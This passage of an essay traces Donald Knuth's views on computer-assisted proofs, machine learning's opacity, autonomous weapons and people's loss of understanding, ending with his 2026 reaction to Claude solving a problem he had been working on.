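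Alpöge tried to produce a version of the proof for human readers. It passed 250,000 pages, according to Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026), and Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Reading it at 100 pages a day would take nearly seven years. KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) noted on November 22 that nobody had yet understood the proof. This doesn't establish Knuth's "cannot", because two days is too little time to understand a proof of this size.

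Length alone doesn't make a proof impossible for people to understand. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes a Lean proof two and a half times as long, which dozens of AI agents wrote in 24 days under the direction of the company's staff. The theorem classifies all finite simple groups, the building blocks of finite groups, into 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions. About 100 mathematicians first proved it in some 15,000 pages, and *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, follows that first proof. People therefore know how the argument goes, though probably few have read all of it. Although people could read the original, the agents found 34 noteworthy places where the published record needed repair.

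Computers have helped prove theorems, as Knuth predicted, and the first major case came much sooner than he had reason to expect. Two famous examples are too few to show whether such proofs make up a "nontrivial percentage" of all theorems. His examples also didn't anticipate that computers might contribute ideas. He described computers that supplied data for a mathematician to think about or checked millions of cases, whereas Claude helped find an argument that had escaped mathematicians for 167 years. That long failure also counts against his first reason for believing P = NP, because the Riemann hypothesis was true even though generations of brilliant people could not show why.

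Tools that find the "aha moments", as Knuth hoped, could now start with the Riemann proof. It may be a better candidate than the snark because a Lean library consists of definitions and intermediate theorems, some of which may express ideas that a person could use, while a SAT solver's record is mostly a list of excluded cases. People may also find a different proof themselves, as they did for the discrepancy problem. In 2015, a year after Knuth gave up on his 20 million steps, the mathematician Terence Tao proved by ordinary argument that every infinite sequence eventually breaks any limit. Specialists can read that proof, though it doesn't explain why a limit of 2 can hold for 1,160 terms but no longer.

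## Did Knuth think machines could understand, and what worried him?

Knuth had long thought that the way ant colonies manage "incredibly organized tasks" might be the key to human cognition. He told InformIT this in 2014, when the computer scientist Alfred Aho asked him whether one general model covers systems such as the Internet and the brain, as the Turing machine does for step-by-step computation. In such systems, many parts work at once and keep responding to their surroundings. Knuth said that they were beyond his ability to comprehend, and that even the ants that invaded his house continually baffled him.

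He gave his reason in 2019, when the AI researcher Lex Fridman asked about the idea in a podcast interview released that December. Knuth said we can at least see what ants are doing. A researcher can watch which ants have met, and has a better chance of measuring their scents and touches than the electric currents in a brain. He suggested thinking of the colony as one being, just as he considers himself one person although he is made of many cells, and said the colony might feel a sting if he smashed an ant.

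Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) had already made the comparison, with a talking ant colony as a character. Knuth added the practical point about measurement, but there is a good objection to it. Fridman brought up the Game of Life, John Conway's grid of squares that switch on or off according to how many of their neighbors are on. Knuth agreed that we know exactly how its parts work, but said this didn't mean he understood life. Artificial neural networks are an even harder case for him. Their owners can read every number inside them at every step, which nobody can do with ants, yet Knuth himself complained that nobody knows what the networks have learned.

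### Understanding and the illusion of it

Knuth admired AI researchers. He told Fridman that people trying to mimic intelligence had advanced computer science "maybe more than any other group", because they kept finding good problems. Many of the combinatorial methods in his own books first came from AI or cryptography.

When asked whether the prospect of intelligent algorithms captivated him, Knuth said it captivated him less than most people in the field. He worried about people who start to believe they have succeeded, because he saw "a huge gap" between really understanding something and giving "the illusion of understanding". When Fridman asked whether one can create something without understanding, Knuth said he did that all the time by using random numbers, but that the gap remained. He didn't call machine intelligence impossible, but he saw nothing coming closer to what he would consider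 intelligent. In the 1981 letter he had credited AI with doing nearly everything that requires "thinking", so he evidently meant more by intelligence than he had meant by "thinking".

Knuth never told Fridman how to recognize real understanding, but he came close when he talked about his own education. In their second conversation, released on the Lex Fridman Podcast in September 2021, he explained why he had switched from physics to mathematics. He could get an A+ on a physics exam but had no idea how anyone would come up with the problems. In mathematics, he knew why the teacher had set each problem and could think of others. He also retold the physicist Richard Feynman's story about teaching in Brazil, where Feynman found that students had learned to pass exams without learning any physics.

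If that is the standard, good answers are weak evidence that a person or a machine understands, and good new questions would be better evidence. Knuth did not apply this test to computers himself, but the "Automated Mathematician" he heard about in 1975 was an attempt to build a program that could pass it.

### What a program has learned

Knuth told Fridman in 2021 that the third program he ever wrote, in the summer of 1957, learned to play tic-tac-toe. It ran on an IBM 650, whose memory held 20,000 decimal digits. The program kept one digit for each position, from 0 for bad to 9 for good, and started them all near the middle. After each game, it raised the digits for the winner's positions and lowered them for the loser's.

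There are 3^9 = 19,683 ways to fill nine squares with an X, an O or nothing, and storing them all would have used almost all the computer's memory. Knuth saved space by treating rotated and mirrored boards as the same, which left fewer than 3,000. He could set the learner, which he called "brain three", against a player that moved at random or one that played perfectly. As he remembered it, two players that began with no knowledge settled into safe draws after about 600 games. The program learned to avoid losing rather than to win brilliantly, which he attributed to how he had designed the rewards.

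Anyone could have looked up what this program had learned, because each digit rated one position. Neural networks are hard to understand because they have a huge number of adjustable values, few of which mean anything on their own, and not simply because they learn from experience.

Knuth found machine learning "hard to trust" for this reason. He also told Fridman in 2019 that it seemed to suit "a certain kind of non geek". "Geek" is his word for the roughly 2% of people, including himself, whose minds suit computers. He thinks their main talent is moving easily between levels, such as knowing that solving some large problem requires adding one to a particular register. Nobody can do that with a large neural network, because the arithmetic and the result are visible but there is no account of how one leads to the other. Knuth therefore objected to the technique partly because it prevents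 the kind of understanding he was best at.

Knuth defended machine learning even as he predicted, in 2019, that theorists would show within ten years "why machine learning doesn't solve everything". Theorists had given binary decision diagrams, a compact way of storing logical functions, a bad name by listing everything they could not do. Knuth then found that the diagrams could do "all kinds of miraculous things". He said he was delighted whenever he could solve a problem he couldn't solve before, even if harder ones remained.

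### Enemies and weapons

Knuth's public worries had begun with algorithms in general. The *New York Times* profiled him in December 2018 under the headline "The Yoda of Silicon Valley". Case Western Reserve University's *Alumnus Donald Knuth highlighted for his pioneering work in algorithms* (2018) shared the profile. Open Culture quotes him as telling the reporter, Siobhan Roberts, "I am worried that algorithms are getting too prominent in the world." He said computer scientists used to fear that nobody was listening to them, and now he feared that too many people were. In the passage that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted, Roberts, not Knuth, calls algorithms that a machine writes as it learns "more worrisome, perhaps" than those people write.

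Knuth gave his fullest answer about the dangers of AI in October 2019, when he took questions on two successive days at Masaryk University in Brno, Czech Republic. Szaniszlo (2020) transcribed both sessions in *Dva bloky otázok a odpovedí od Donalda Knutha na FI MU*. Knuth began by joking that he preferred real intelligence to artificial intelligence. He said he had always valued AI as a way to invent better algorithms, rather than as a source of programs whose answers he would believe. He imagined a really good algorithm for deciding which students should graduate, and asked whether he should let it decide, or try to understand how it worked and see whether it had some value.

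Knuth once designed SOL, a language for simulating systems, and found that he learned much more from writing a model than from running it. He almost thought of removing the output statements, so that people would use the language to clarify their ideas rather than to get answers they would then believe. He told an audience that nobody seemed to understand what he was saying.

Knuth called the military danger "extremely pressing". He recommended *Slaughterbots*, a short film from 2017 in which small drones hunt down and kill chosen people, and said that programmers could more or less do this already. The next day he called for a ban on autonomous weapons. His friend Stuart Russell, an AI researcher, helped make the film. Knuth thought Russell had the best ideas so far about how to prepare for such dangers, but they did not satisfy him because he thought they assumed that people are rational.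 That is a little unfair to Russell. His book *Human Compatible*, which came out on the day of Knuth's first session, discusses at length how a machine could learn what people want even though they often act irrationally.

Knuth distinguished between using machine learning with and without an adversary. When scientists look for patterns in stars or try to identify diseases, he said, the only enemy is ignorance, and machine learning is "wonderful" even though nobody understands how it works. But he said "everything gets bad" when somebody with an adversary uses the same algorithm.

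### Copilot and the loss of control

In the 2021 interview, Fridman described Copilot, a new tool from GitHub and OpenAI. A programmer writes the first line of a function and a comment about its purpose, and Copilot fills in the rest. Fridman said the result was not provably right but often very good. Knuth asked, "But how do you know whether it did a good job or not?" Fridman answered that one could look at many examples, and that the programmer's job was now to fix code instead of writing it from scratch.

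Knuth expected people to lose "more and more control" over machines every year. He remembered a lecturer at Caltech in the 1960s whose talks were thrilling but hard to recall an hour later. The lecturer believed it didn't matter whether a computer got the right answer, so long as the boss paid for it. Knuth thought the world was moving that way, since people accepted more and more things because they seemed to work. He expected each year's systems to build on the previous year's, so that in five or ten years people would be even further from knowing why a decision was made.

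When Fridman suggested that Knuth was on the side of correctness rather than beauty or happiness, Knuth replied, "I'm on the side of understanding." He again welcomed better medical diagnosis and help with scientific experiments, and again brought up the slaughterbot. He also suggested that this kind of technology might be why we pick up no signals from extraterrestrials. He had made a similar joke in 2019, when he said extraterrestrials might all have discovered machine learning and blown each other up.

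Fridman then spoke of "existential threats" from AI. Knuth did not take up the phrase, but said that people could do far more harm than they could a hundred years ago, which places the danger in how people use machines rather than in any goals machines might have.

He did have one reason for optimism. Somebody had invented the pencils, books, tables and microphones in the room, and although some of the world's many inventions were bound to cause trouble, he found it amazing that so much worked. Fridman said this was the source of his own optimism, including about AI. People drive over bridges without knowing how they work, he said, because many brilliant people have each built a small part, and when something fails, others can improve it. Knuth replied that the improvements he knew how to make required people to be rational, and he was losing confidence that they were. Fridman teased him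 for analyzing the worst case, as he does with algorithms, and said most people want to be good to each other. By the end of the interview, Knuth was saying that the decisions leaders face are probably too hard for any human being, and that he hoped algorithms could help.

### When is it enough that something works?

The bridge is a poor comparison for AI. Engineers know why a bridge stays up, even if drivers don't, and they can calculate the load that would bring it down. No one could do the same for a large neural network. Anesthetics would have been a better example. Doctors used ether for more than a century with no agreed explanation of how it worked. They were right to use it, because they had seen it work on many patients and could watch each new one closely.

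Such a record is good evidence as long as new cases resemble the old ones. An opponent looks for cases that don't, which is a strong reason to accept Knuth's distinction between uses with and without an enemy. But the distinction is not enough, because medical diagnosis, his favorite example of a good use, can fail in just the way he feared even when nobody is trying to fool the system. John Zech and colleagues reported in 2018 that a network trained to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays often did worse on images from other hospitals. It could identify which hospital an image came from, and some hospitals had many more pneumonia patients than others, so it could score well without relying on the lungs.

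Knuth had made the mistake of trusting examples himself. He told the audience in Brno about a master's student in the 1970s who wrote a system for exchanging technical reports with other universities. Knuth was busy, and the program was about the right length and gave the right output on a small sample, so he gave it an A. A month later a secretary called to say it was causing trouble. When he read the code, he found a new kind of error on every page and a sorting routine that would have run a hundred times faster with one character changed. The design rested on a false assumption about the text editor, and nobody could repair it.

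A person wrote that program, so opaque AI is not the only thing that can pass a test and then fail. Knuth found the problem by reading the code, and reading the code is also the best answer to his question about Copilot. Nobody can say how the model arrives at a function, but the function itself is ordinary code that a programmer can read and test. Similarly, anyone can check a SAT solver's solution by putting the values back into the conditions. In both cases, as with a computer-verified proof, people can trust the result without understanding how it was produced.

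Knuth told InformIT that he would never know whether his program for the letter A draws a "correct" A, and that he had learned to live with this. But he added that even when nobody can define what a correct final result is, parts of the system must still be correct.

His worry is therefore strongest where people cannot independently check an answer. If an algorithm decides that a student should not graduate, no calculation can show whether it was right, and the student deserves a reason. His point that each year's systems are built on the previous year's is also sound, because checking only helps if people keep doing it, and they have little incentive to check a tool that is usually right.

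### Questions he would not answer

Fridman also asked about Roger Penrose, the physicist who argues that mathematicians can discover truths that no computation could reach. Knuth said he could answer yes or no, but would have no reason for either. He compared it to asking how many angels can dance on the head of a pin, and didn't want anybody to believe an answer just because it came from him. He said John McCarthy had been "totally unimpressed" by such arguments. Knuth did not consider the question of whether machines can think important, and was more interested in knowing about the Riemann hypothesis.

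He had said that we would never know whether the mind is more than a computation, but when Fridman objected that science might find out, he agreed that this was "absolutely possible". He allowed that people might understand consciousness someday, though the last time he checked it was "still 200 years away". Twenty years earlier he had heard neurologists explain that the brain starts an action before the person is aware of deciding on it. He also knew of a model of the brain by the computer scientist Christos Papadimitriou and two colleagues, which comes with a simple programming language for testing hypotheses. The explanation he liked best has many small parts and nobody in charge, like the ant colony. All the things he might say next compete inside his head, as if in a vote, and the winner becomes his next sentence.

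His refusal to speculate was partly a matter of temperament. In 1999 he gave lectures on faith and science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published in 2001 as *Things a Computer Scientist Rarely Talks About*. They drew on his study of a sample of Bible verses, and he told Fridman in 2019 that the study had mostly taught him what he didn't know. He was glad that nobody could prove or disprove God's existence, because a proof would spoil the mystery. In Brno someone asked whether he would want to live on as a computer simulation of his brain. He answered with a Gershwin song about Methuselah, who lived nine hundred years without much joy, and said that "there's more to living than thinking".

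Knuth could leave open whether a machine has a mind, but he still wanted to know how it reached its answers. In *The Dawn of Rigour in the Art of Programming*, he answered questions that Sengupta and Rao had prepared for a 2021 magazine issue. His replies appeared in early 2023, so he may have written some of them just after ChatGPT's release. He said that the purpose of machine learning "should be insight, not results", and that the big potential problem was that nobody could understand how deep neural networks reach their conclusions. He also doubted that machine learning could find exact structures such as orthogonal Latin squares. These are two square grids in which each symbol appears once in every row and column, and laying one grid over the other produces every possible pair of symbols exactly once.

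In April 2023 Knuth put twenty questions to ChatGPT. According to cusy's *Don Knuth names his latest work after Claude.ai*, he concluded that it was "studying the task of how to fake it". Three years later Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 solved an open problem that he had been working on for several weeks. Knuth named a paper after the model, *Claude's Cycles*, in which he called this a "dramatic advance in automatic deduction and creative problem solving" and wrote that he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI "one of these days" (quoted in Willison 2026).
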